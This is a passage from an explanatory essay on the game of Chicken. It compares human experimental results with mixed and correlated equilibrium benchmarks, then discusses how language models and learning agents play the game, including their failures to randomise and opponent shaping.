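| High information, counterfactual bars | 58% | 26% | 17% | about 405 |
| High information, average bars | 44% | 34% | 23% | about 375 |

With low information and counterfactual bars, play was almost entirely one-sided. Most pairs ended up at or near a pure equilibrium, so one partner got close to 600 a round and the other close to 200. Taking turns would have given each about 400. The partner getting 200 could not know that the other was getting 600, or that a better arrangement existed.

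Average bars produced far more mutual yielding, probably because of how they are calculated. When two players happen to yield together for a while, the average for yielding climbs towards 500, while the average for daring stays where earlier crashes left it. Counterfactual bars would instead show both players that daring would have earned 600. Friedman and colleagues found the same difference in simulations of players who follow simple regret rules. Both players yielded in 41% to 58% of rounds with average regret, and in at most 14% with counterfactual regret.

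With low information and average bars, the overall frequencies look roughly like the best correlated equilibrium, but only 36% of individual pairs had payoffs that are possible in some correlated equilibrium. This is a modest success, since such payoffs make up 27% of the feasible range. With low information and counterfactual bars, the share of pairs with such payoffs was 57%, mostly because of the pure equilibria.

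With high information, mutual yielding was the most common outcome under both kinds of bars, and more common than any correlated equilibrium of this game allows. In the sessions with counterfactual bars, participants were less likely to switch to an action the more it seemed they would have gained from it. This fits the theory of retaliation, since players can deter daring only if they can see it. But participants with high information also had more time per round, 6 to 8 seconds instead of 4, which may have helped them think ahead.

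Participants with high information didn't clearly earn more than those with low information. They yielded together more often, but they also crashed about twice as often, which cancelled most of the gain.

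## The mixed equilibrium as a yardstick for human cooperation

The mixed equilibrium gives the rate at which players would yield if they cared only about their own payoffs and had no way to coordinate. In the running example, that rate is 60%. An experimenter who used zero as the baseline, as in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, would mistake all of this self-interested yielding for cooperation.

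The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison. In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues, 2007), students played either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a snowdrift game. They yielded 29% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 48% in the snowdrift game, so the snowdrift players were more cooperative if the baseline is zero in both games. The snowdrift payoffs were T = 300, R = 200, S = 100 and P = 0, so a and b are both 100 and players yield 50% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. The snowdrift players therefore yielded about as often as selfish players would, while the Prisoner's Dilemma players yielded 29 points more than selfish players, who would never yield in that game.

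### Why the yielding rate is not enough

In the running example, two players who each independently yield 60% of the time have an expected payoff of 5.4. Two players who always choose opposite actions have a higher expected payoff, 6, even though they yield only 50% of the time on average.

If y is the share of choices that are yielding and c is the share of meetings that end in a crash, the average payoff in the running example is

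5 + 2y − 5c.

If players yield at rate y and crash in a share c of meetings, both yield in a share 2y − 1 + c and exactly one dares in a share 2(1 − y − c). At a yielding rate of 60%, the average payoff can be as low as 4.2, if the two players always choose the same action, or as high as 6.2, if they never crash. An experimenter therefore needs to report the crash rate as well as the yielding rate.

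The correlation between the two players' choices shows why the crash rate is high or low. Statisticians write it as φ, and here

c = (1 − y)² + φy(1 − y).

The correlation between players' choices is 0 when the choices are independent, −1 when players always choose opposite actions and +1 when they always choose the same one. A negative correlation suggests that players have found a way to take different roles, and a positive one that they respond to each other's actions with the same action. Players can earn more than the mixed equilibrium payoff in either case. In Friedman and colleagues' repeated games with counterfactual bars, the correlation was about −0.7 with low information and +0.4 with high information, and average payoffs were above the mixed equilibrium's in both.

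A fourth measure is the share of the gap between the mixed equilibrium payoff v and mutual yielding that the players close:

(average payoff − v)/(R − v).

| Arrangement in the running example | Yielding | Crash | Correlation | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action every time, 60% yielding | 60% | 40% | 1 | −75% |
| Mixed equilibrium | 60% | 16% | 0 | 0% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0% | −1 | 37.5% |
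| Best correlated equilibrium | 71% | 0% | −0.4 | 64% |
| Mutual yielding | 100% | 0% | undefined | 100% |

If T is 12, mutual yielding is no longer efficient, and players who take turns daring close more than 100% of the gap.

Self-interested players can do better than the benchmark without being generous if they share a signal or a history. Correlated equilibria of the running example have yielding rates from 37.5% to 71%, and such players could produce any rate in that range. The mixed equilibrium is a benchmark for players who share neither a signal nor a history.

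### Duffy and Feltovich's experiment

Duffy and Feltovich tested the running example with 192 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, in 16 sessions of 12 people. Each participant played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without, and half the sessions began with the recommendations. Partners changed from round to round and remained anonymous, which left little reason to build a reputation. Participants saw the actions labeled X and Y. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random from each half and paid a dollar per point, plus a $5 show-up fee.

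Without recommendations, the overall results were very close to the mixed equilibrium.

| | Both yield | One dares alone | Crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 36% | 48% | 16% | 5.4 |
| Participants | 34.3% | 49.7% | 15.9% | 5.39 |

Participants yielded 59% of the time, and the correlation between partners' choices was about −0.03. Duffy and Feltovich also calculated a correlation for every block of five rounds in every session. Only 4 of the 64 correlations were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

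They also report that participants would have earned only 0.08 points less per round if they had always chosen the other action. We would expect this of indifferent players, but it isn't further evidence for the mixed equilibrium, because the figure follows arithmetically from the outcome shares in the table.

The match is much weaker in individual sessions. Only 7 of the 16 sessions were close to the mixed equilibrium after the first five rounds. Three started near it and drifted towards the pure equilibrium in which player 2 dares, three stayed part of the way towards that equilibrium throughout, and three leaned towards the other pure equilibrium. Overall, player 1 yielded 63% of the time and player 2 yielded 56%. The payoffs don't explain this difference, and it is large enough that a statistical test rejects the mixed equilibrium when (9, 3) and (3, 9) are treated as separate outcomes.

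The drift makes sense if participants kept the same role for a whole session, because each session then contained two populations that met only each other. Some sessions drifted one way and some the other, which would help explain why the totals look so much like the mixed equilibrium.

### The effect of recommendations

Cason and Sharma had tested only a device that promised more than the mixed equilibrium, so their participants may have followed it simply because it offered more money. Duffy and Feltovich therefore used four devices, each in four sessions:

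- *good*: Aumann's device, with equal chances of mutual yielding and of each player daring alone, worth 6.33 if everyone obeys
- *Nash*: the coin flip, worth 6
- *bad*: a 20% chance of a crash and a 40% chance of each player daring alone, worth 4.8
- *very good*: an 80% chance of mutual yielding and a 10% chance of each player daring alone, worth 6.8.

The good, Nash and bad devices are correlated equilibria, but the very good device is not, because a player told to yield expects 8 from daring and only 6.56 from yielding if the other player obeys. It was included to check whether participants would follow any recommendation, perhaps to please the experimenters.

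Participants who ignored their recommendations and played the mixed equilibrium would, by chance, match a "dare" recommendation 40% of the time and a "yield" recommendation 60% of the time. The yielding rates, correlations and gaps in this table are calculated from the published outcome shares and payoffs.

| Device | Obeyed "dare" | Obeyed "yield" | Yielding | Crash | Correlation | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
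| None | | | 59% | 15.9% | −0.03 | −1% |
| Good | 73.5% | 73.2% | 57% | 14.0% | −0.18 | 3% |
| Nash | 56.7% | 77.7% | 61% | 11.3% | −0.18 | 16% |
| Bad | 47.7% | 63.1% | 57% | 19.2% | 0.02 | −14% |
| Very good | 51.1% | 60.8% | 60% | 16.9% | 0.03 | −3% |

The yielding rate hardly changes from row to row, so it doesn't reveal the effect of the recommendations. The correlation shows that participants used the good and Nash devices to take different roles and mostly ignored the other devices. With the good device, they yielded slightly less often than without any device, yet crashed less and earned slightly more.

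Participants seem to have learned to disregard the very good device. In the last five rounds with it, they obeyed "yield" 54% of the time and "dare" only 23%. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only if these form a correlated equilibrium that pays more than the available Nash equilibria. The coin flip meets this condition if we compare its payoff with that of the mixed equilibrium.

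The gains were small. If players had always obeyed, they would have closed 37.5% of the gap under the Nash device and 58% under the good one. Average payoffs also did not differ statistically significantly between the four devices, but with only four sessions per device, the test could detect only large differences.

### More or less yielding than predicted

Other experiments have used payoffs with different predictions. In Kümmerli and colleagues' snowdrift game, 48 students in Lausanne played 12 rounds with the same partner. Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008), in *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game*, asked 94 students in Bari to choose a probability of daring, with T = 3/4, R = 1/2, S = 1/4 and P = 0. The predicted probability is again 50%.

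In *If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly*, Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013) ran snowdrift games with students in Wenzhou. The students played 25 rounds in groups of five, each facing the other four in every round. The payoffs were T = 1 + r, R = 1, S = 1 − r and P = 0, where r is higher when shovelling costs more. Here a = r and b = 1 − r, so the yielding rate in the mixed equilibrium is 1 − r.

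Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) recruited 541 people at a fair in Barcelona for *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*. Participants had a new partner and new payoffs each round. R was always 10 and P was always 5, but T and S varied, so participants sometimes played Chicken and sometimes another game.

| Experiment | Predicted yielding | Observed yielding |
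|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Feltovich, no recommendations | 60% | 59% |
| Kümmerli and colleagues | 50% | 48% |
| Neugebauer and colleagues | 50% | about 59% |
| Jiang and colleagues, r = 0.2 | 80% | most often 3 in 5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, r = 0.8 | 20% | most often 1 in 5 |
| Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues, Chicken games | 50% on average | 40% |

(In Bari, 41 students chose to yield for certain, 24 chose to dare for certain and 29 chose something in between. The 59% assumes that the last group averaged one half. Neugebauer and colleagues report only that yielding was significantly more common than daring.)

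For a repeated game, the Lausanne result is surprisingly close to the benchmark. Players averaged about 145 points a round, against 150 in the mixed equilibrium. Every outcome except a crash has an average payoff of 200, so about 27% of rounds must have ended in a crash. Players who each yielded independently 48% of the time would crash about as often. Twelve rounds with one partner gave these students a chance to take turns or retaliate, but there is no sign in the totals that they coordinated.

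In Wenzhou, students responded to the cost of shovelling in the predicted direction, but less strongly than predicted. When r was 0.2, 49% of groups had exactly three members who yielded. If students had each yielded independently 80% of the time, 20% of groups would have had three, and four would have been the most common number. When r was 0.8, students' average payoff per round was between 1.72 and 2.15, with 95% confidence, compared with 1.44 in the mixed equilibrium. This implies that 46% to 57% of pairings ended in mutual daring, compared with the predicted 64%.

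*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* proposes a different benchmark, called *co-action*. It argues that players who know they are equally rational and in the same position should expect each other to choose the same strategy, so each should pick the strategy that is best when both use it. Co-action predicts constant yielding whenever 2R ≥ T + S, which holds for every game in the table except some of those in Barcelona, but nobody came close to yielding constantly. The paper suggests that real behaviour may fall between co-action and Nash equilibrium, but the Barcelona participants yielded less often than either benchmark predicts.

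### Points and preferences

All these predictions are based on the assumption that points or money measure everything the players care about. Duffy and Feltovich assume that their participants were risk neutral, and a different assumption changes the benchmark considerably. A common way to model risk aversion is to value money at its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If participants value money this way and think only about their winnings from one round, 0, 3, 7 and 9 dollars are worth 0, 1.73, 2.65 and 3. This gives a = 0.35 and b = 1.73, and a predicted yielding rate of 83%. Duffy and Feltovich observed a rate of 59%, which would be remarkably aggressive by that standard.

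That is probably too extreme. If participants add the $5 fee to their winnings before taking the square root, the prediction falls to 68%, and it falls further towards 60% if they also consider the rest of their money. But nobody measured how these participants thought about risk.

Concern for the other player also changes the prediction. If each player in the running example counts the other's points at a tenth of their own, a becomes 1.6, b becomes 3.9, and the predicted yielding rate rises to 71%. If they count the other's points at half, daring against a yielder brings no gain. The benchmark is useful because even mild kindness should clearly raise the yielding rate. But rivalry, meaning a wish to see the other player lose, lowers the rate, so a result of 59% might come from selfish, risk-neutral players or from players whose caution and rivalry cancel out.

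The way experimenters pay people matters too. In Lausanne, only the four highest scorers in each game won money. A student who was behind had little to lose by gambling, so the correct benchmark may have been below 50%. Kuper-Smith and Korn found that yielding also depends heavily on which outcomes count as losses, although this makes no difference to the mixed equilibrium.

### What an average can hide

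Neugebauer and colleagues also asked participants what they would do if they knew their partner's choice. They classified the 53% who would do the opposite of their partner as self-interested. Another 30% would yield whatever the partner did, 6% would always dare, 5% would copy the partner, and the rest fitted none of these types. The average can therefore be near the benchmark even when a large minority of people aren't maximising their own payoffs.

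Generous players may have no effect on the average payoff. Suppose that 30% of the players in the running example always yield out of kindness, and the rest are selfish. If more than 60% of all choices were yielding, the selfish players would do better by daring, so they dare more until the total is back at 60%. They end up yielding 43% of the time. The yielding rate, the crash rate and the average payoff are then the same as if everyone were selfish. Kindness changes these totals only when more than 60% of players always yield.

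This adjustment takes experience, which may explain why yielding exceeded the benchmark in Bari, where students made their choice once. (The share of kind players may also depend on the payoffs. Neugebauer and colleagues point out that in their game, yielding to a partner who yields shares the money more equally but doesn't increase the total. In the running example it adds 2 points.)

In Barcelona, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort participants by how often they yielded in each type of game. They interpreted four of the five groups as following simple rules:

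- *Optimists* (20%) go for the highest payoff, so they dare in Chicken.
- *Pessimists* (21%) avoid the worst payoff, so they yield.
- *Envious* players (30%) try not to earn less than their partner, so they dare.
- *Trustful* players (17%) yield almost everywhere.

The remaining 12% seemed to choose at random. These rules imply about 44% yielding in Chicken whatever the exact values of T and S, which is fairly close to the observed 40%. The mixed equilibrium instead predicts 17% yielding when T = 15 and S = 6, and 80% when T = 11 and S = 9. The average yielding rate over many payoffs can't show which account is right.

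In the same experiment, participants yielded 49% of the time across all the games, close to the average equilibrium prediction of 50%. The match is misleading because errors in individual games cancelled out. Participants yielded 29% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the predicted rate was zero, and only 80% of the time in a game where yielding is always the better choice.

### When mistakes look like equilibrium

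People who understood nothing and pressed a button at random would yield 50% of the time. The mixed equilibrium predicts the same rate in the Lausanne and Bari games, so those games are poor tests of it. The running example is only slightly better, because players who lean towards the more profitable action but make mistakes will yield between 50% and 60% of the time.

A prediction far from one half is more informative. In Wenzhou, students yielded too little when the prediction was 80% and apparently too much when it was 20%, as we would expect if mistakes pulled both rates towards 50%. But mistakes can't explain the single-population result of Oprea and colleagues, whose participants yielded 31% of the time against a prediction of 33%. They could watch the whole population and adjust continuously, so they had far more chance to correct mistakes.

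Limited reasoning can also produce results similar to the equilibrium. Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno (2016), in *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games*, study players who differ in how many steps ahead they think. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players assume that everyone else is at level 0 and choose the best response. Players at each higher level assume that everyone else is at some lower level. Earlier research cited in the paper found that a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5 steps fits many experiments. With this distribution, the model gives the following results for the running example.

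| Level | Share of players | Expects others to yield | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | | Random |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | Yield |
| 2 | 25% | 80% | Dare |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | Yield |
| 4 | 5% | 61% | Dare |
| 5 or more | 2% | 58–59% | Yield |

Overall, these players yield 59% of the time, the same rate as Duffy and Feltovich's participants, even though most of the players hold false beliefs about the others and nobody above level 0 randomises. The overall rate ends up near 60% because each level above 0 dares if the levels below it yield more than 60% of the time, and yields if they yield less often.

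The two theories make different predictions for other payoffs. If P falls to −3 in the running example, the mixed equilibrium predicts 75% yielding. Under the other theory, level-2 players still dare because they expect 80% of others to yield, but everyone at level 3 or above now yields, so total yielding is only 64%. Duffy and Feltovich used a single set of payoffs, so their results can't distinguish players in equilibrium from players who think one or two steps ahead.

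## How language models and trained agents play Chicken

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes by randomly sampling one word or piece of a word at a time, so it can give different answers to the same question. Companies use these models as agents that negotiate and buy on people's behalf, and two agents that deal with each other may run on the same model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models play differently when a prompt tells them how similar the other player is to them.

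Their game of Chicken had T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −10. Here a = 1 and b = 9, so in the mixed equilibrium each player yields 90% of the time, they crash in 1% of meetings, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1. Mutual yielding gives each player 0, and the coin flip also gives each player 0 on average.

Five models played this game: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and called the actions A0 and A1, so the wording did not suggest cooperation. It also said how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, from 0% to 100%, and that the other agent had the same information. Each model gave a percentage for each action, and the rules said that a random draw using those percentages would select one. Kundu and colleagues collected ten answers for each setting.

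With no mention of similarity, most of the models stated the equilibrium rate of 90% yielding. With a similarity score they yielded more, usually 100% of the time. There were three exceptions:

- Claude yielded between 70% and 90% of the time at scores below 80%.
- Gemini's yielding fell to 70% at a score of 0%.
- Gemma's yielding fell to zero at a score of 0%.

### What 90% yielding means

A selfish player would yield 90% of the time in this game, though that rate looks very cooperative. Daring gains 1 point against a yielder and loses 9 against a darer, so it raises a player's expected score only if the other player yields more than 90% of the time. By the measures used above for human players, a pair of models that each yield 90% of the time closes none of the gap between the mixed equilibrium and mutual yielding.

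A pair that always yields closes the whole gap, though the gap is only a tenth of a point. Even this isn't strong evidence of goodwill. Against an opponent who yields 90% of the time, always yielding earns the same on average as the equilibrium mixture, and it is safer, since its worst expected payoff is −1 rather than −1.9. A little caution would be enough to move a model from yielding 90% of the time to always yielding.

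### Why similarity might matter

There is also a selfish argument for yielding to a copy of yourself. If the other player reasons exactly as you do, they will probably make the same choice, and two players who yield do better than two who dare. Philosophers disagree about this argument. Evidential decision theory accepts it because your choice is evidence about the other player's, while causal decision theory rejects it because your choice has no effect on theirs.

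The argument resembles co-action, the benchmark that fitted human players badly, but Kundu and colleagues allow for degrees of it. Their parameter λ is the chance that the other player makes the same change of strategy as you do. A strategy is in equilibrium if neither player wants to change it after taking λ into account. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Suppose both players always yield, and one considers daring slightly more often. Each extra dare gains T − R. But with probability λ the other player makes the same change, and each extra dare on their side costs R − S. Mutual yielding therefore survives when

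λ(R − S) ≥ T − R.

In the running example, this condition is 4λ ≥ 2, so a similarity of one half is enough for both players to always yield. In the game the models played, it is λ ≥ 1, so only exact copies would always yield. If T is 12 in the running example, no similarity is enough, and exact copies would each dare one time in sixteen, which is the best shared rate found earlier.

| Similarity | Predicted yielding, Kundu and colleagues' game | Predicted yielding, running example |
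|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 92% | 71% |
| 25% | 94% | 84% |
| 50% | 97% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models mostly jumped to yielding 100% of the time at scores where the theory predicts only a small rise. In their game, selfish play is only ten percentage points below full yielding, so a gradual response would be hard to detect. The running example would be a better test.

The models also probably don't weigh the similarity score as evidence. Kundu and colleagues tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than Chicken. Gemini and Claude cooperated more when the score was high, even when the prompt explained that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, defected even when told that the other player was 100% similar.

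In Chicken, a low score may be more dangerous than a meaningless one. The drop at 0% came from reasoning that a completely different player won't choose the same action, so daring is safe, but the other player has received the same message. If two copies of Gemma were each told they had nothing in common, both would dare and crash every time, for −10 each. Two copies of Gemini, each yielding 70% of the time, would crash in 9% of meetings and average −0.9 each, nine times the loss in the mixed equilibrium.

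### Whether models can randomise

Stating a plan to yield 90% of the time is easier than following it. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose a single action, with a fresh conversation for each choice. In one task, which had no opponent, Foster told the model to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise.

None of the models could do this reliably unaided. When they reasoned before answering and the two probabilities were unequal, they nearly always chose the more likely letter. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B always did. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 answers, while following the instructions would have produced about 166 such answers.

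Now imagine two such models in Chicken. Both work out the mixed equilibrium correctly, and both then take whichever action has the higher probability.

| Game | Equilibrium yielding | Payoff in the mixed equilibrium | Payoff if both take the likelier action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues' game | 90% | −0.1 | 0 |
| Running example | 60% | 5.4 | 7 |
| Running example with T = 12 | 37.5% | 4.5 | 0 |
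| Running example with P = 2 | 33% | 4.33 | 2 |

The failure to randomise leads to mutual yielding, which is efficient, in the first two games and to a crash at every meeting in the last two. The outcome depends on whether the equilibrium rate of yielding is above or below one half. The models' disposition to cooperate is the same in all four rows, so an experimenter who saw only the running example might wrongly conclude that the models were generous.

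An opponent who noticed that a model always yields could dare every time and get 9 points, leaving the model with 3, instead of the 7 each they would get if both yielded.

Foster also had the models play an asymmetric version of Matching Pennies. Unlike Chicken, this game has no pure equilibrium, but in both games a player's mixed-equilibrium rate depends on the opponent's payoffs. Foster raised one of the first player's prizes from two to eight times the basic amount. In equilibrium, the first player should still choose the action with that prize half the time.

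All six models went for the prize instead in at least 95% of their answers at the highest level, as did 96% of people in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt. This makes it even harder to believe the mixed equilibrium's prediction that a player in Chicken won't change how they play when only their own crash payoff gets worse. A model that follows its own payoffs would presumably become more careful.

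In a sample of the models' written reasoning, Gemma, Qwen and Claude (in the second player's role) always computed the equilibrium mixture but then went wrong by arguing for one action. In one answer, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then argued for a single action "since I have to pick one".

A model's average choice rate can match the mixed equilibrium even if the model never randomizes. When the two actions had equal prizes, Gemma in the first player's role picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 answers. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so Gemma chose each one exactly 50% of the time, which is the equilibrium rate. In a game of Chicken where the equilibrium rate is also one half, two copies of a model that chose this way would either both yield or both crash if given the same prompt.

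Showing the models their previous choices produced a different problem. When told to mix equally over ten decisions, five of the six models switched letters at least 80% of the time, and all 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. An opponent could easily exploit these patterns.

When the prompt supplied the probabilities, a random-number tool cut the average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game itself, Claude and Luna mostly used the tool and came close to equilibrium, but Gemma drew a number in only 7% of its decisions once the prizes were unequal. Kundu and colleagues had the models state percentages instead, which tests whether a model can choose a mixture but not whether it can carry one out.

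### Differences between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across generations, it fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash series.

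These figures come from ten games that Affonso groups under cooperation, mainly versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and games about contributing to a common fund. None of the ten is Chicken. The most similar to Chicken is a game about a crowded bar, where each person chooses whether to go or stay home and does better by doing the opposite of what most others do.

Affonso instead classifies Chicken as a game about risk, along with a version in which the crash is worse. Each model's score is how often it chose the risky action. Although the 25 models differed greatly in how much they cooperated, most of them rarely failed to yield, and 20 scored below 0.09.

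That is not so puzzling, since even selfish players often yield in Chicken, and a model can be at the bottom of one table and look gentle in the other. Whether these models yielded more than selfish players would is unclear, because Affonso doesn't give the payoffs for the two Chicken games. Daring 9% of the time would be roughly the equilibrium rate in Kundu and colleagues' game, but far below it in the running example. Some opponents also followed fixed strategies, and a selfish player should dare every time against one that always yields.

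### An internal push towards cooperation

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) looked inside four older open models, two sizes each of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, for the source of their cooperation. When asked for an immediate answer in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the three larger models cooperated in every round, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, nearly always defected.

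A language model processes a prompt in layers, and researchers can estimate how likely each action is at each layer. In the smallest model, defecting was more likely throughout the first three quarters of the layers. The estimated probability of cooperating then rose sharply to 95%, before the last layer reduced it to 39%. The larger Llama showed the same sharp rise, but its last layer reduced the probability only to 82%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found a single direction in the smallest model's internal activity that controls the choice. By fixing its value, they could set the probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to about 93%.

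The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" triggered this behavior. When the actions were called Circle and Square, with the same payoffs, the larger models no longer cooperated in every round, and the smallest model's late surge disappeared.

They did not test Chicken. They also generated 48 games at random, twelve of which have two pure equilibria, but none of the twelve has Chicken's payoff order. The result still suggests avoiding the label "Cooperate" for the yielding action when testing Chicken. Kundu and colleagues used neutral labels, so that word cannot explain why their models yielded.

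Even if the same push exists in Chicken, it wouldn't necessarily suppress equilibrium play, because when a model yields to an opponent who dares, the two are already in a pure equilibrium.

Battle of the Sexes is the game closest to Chicken in these experiments. When different models met and answered immediately, eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on the outcome that the first player preferred, although the second player was told in the prompt that the other outcome gave it a higher payoff. This looks like the convention between owners and intruders. But the first player's preferred action was also listed first in the prompt, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos can't tell whether the models were following the order of the players or the order of the actions.

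The 32-billion-parameter Qwen did much worse against its own copy. With all randomness switched off, both alternated between the two actions, always out of step, so they failed to coordinate in all 50 rounds and earned nothing.

### Agents that learn, and agents that shape the learner

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making actions more likely when they bring higher payoffs. Two simple learners in Chicken behave like the two separate populations described earlier, so one ends up always daring and the other always yielding.

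Some researchers instead train agents to account for how the opponent learns, which they call *opponent shaping*. The running example shows why this helps against a simple learner. Suppose the learner raises its rate of yielding by 10 percentage points for every point by which the expected payoff from yielding currently exceeds that from daring. If the shaper dares one percentage point more often, yielding becomes 0.05 points more attractive to the learner, which then yields half a percentage point more often.

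At the mixed equilibrium, the shaper's own payoff doesn't depend directly on how often it dares. But daring more leads the learner to yield more, and each extra percentage point of yielding is worth 0.06 points to the shaper. As the learner yields more, daring becomes better still for the shaper. They end at the pure equilibrium where the shaper gets 9 and the learner gets 3, so the shaper gets the benefit of a commitment without having to give up its ability to yield.

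Shaping is less one-sided in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner's best response to constant defection is to defect too, so a shaper that wants more than the payoff for mutual defection has to give the learner some reason to cooperate, whereas in Chicken it only has to keep daring.

When two shapers meet, each treats the other as a simple learner. If both start by yielding half the time, both dare more often to teach the other to yield, until they crash every time and stay there. Yielding one percentage point more often would immediately gain a shaper 0.03 points, but it predicts that the same amount of daring will gain it 0.045 points by getting the other to yield more. The other shaper doesn't yield more, because it makes the same prediction.

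The result depends on how strongly each shaper expects the other to respond. If a 1-point advantage changes a learner's chance of yielding by only 5 percentage points, permanent crashing is no longer stable. Two identical shapers then settle at yielding 20% of the time, crash in 64% of meetings and average 2.2 points, less than the 3 that either could guarantee by always yielding. Any small difference between them will eventually make one the darer and the other the yielder, but they may crash many times first.

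These agents choose one fixed rate of daring and have no memory of earlier rounds. With memory, a shaper could also punish daring and reward yielding, which makes mutual yielding possible. It would have little reason to do this against a simple learner, since it gets 9 by always daring and only 7 when both yield. Against another shaper, though, getting 7 would be much better than crashing.
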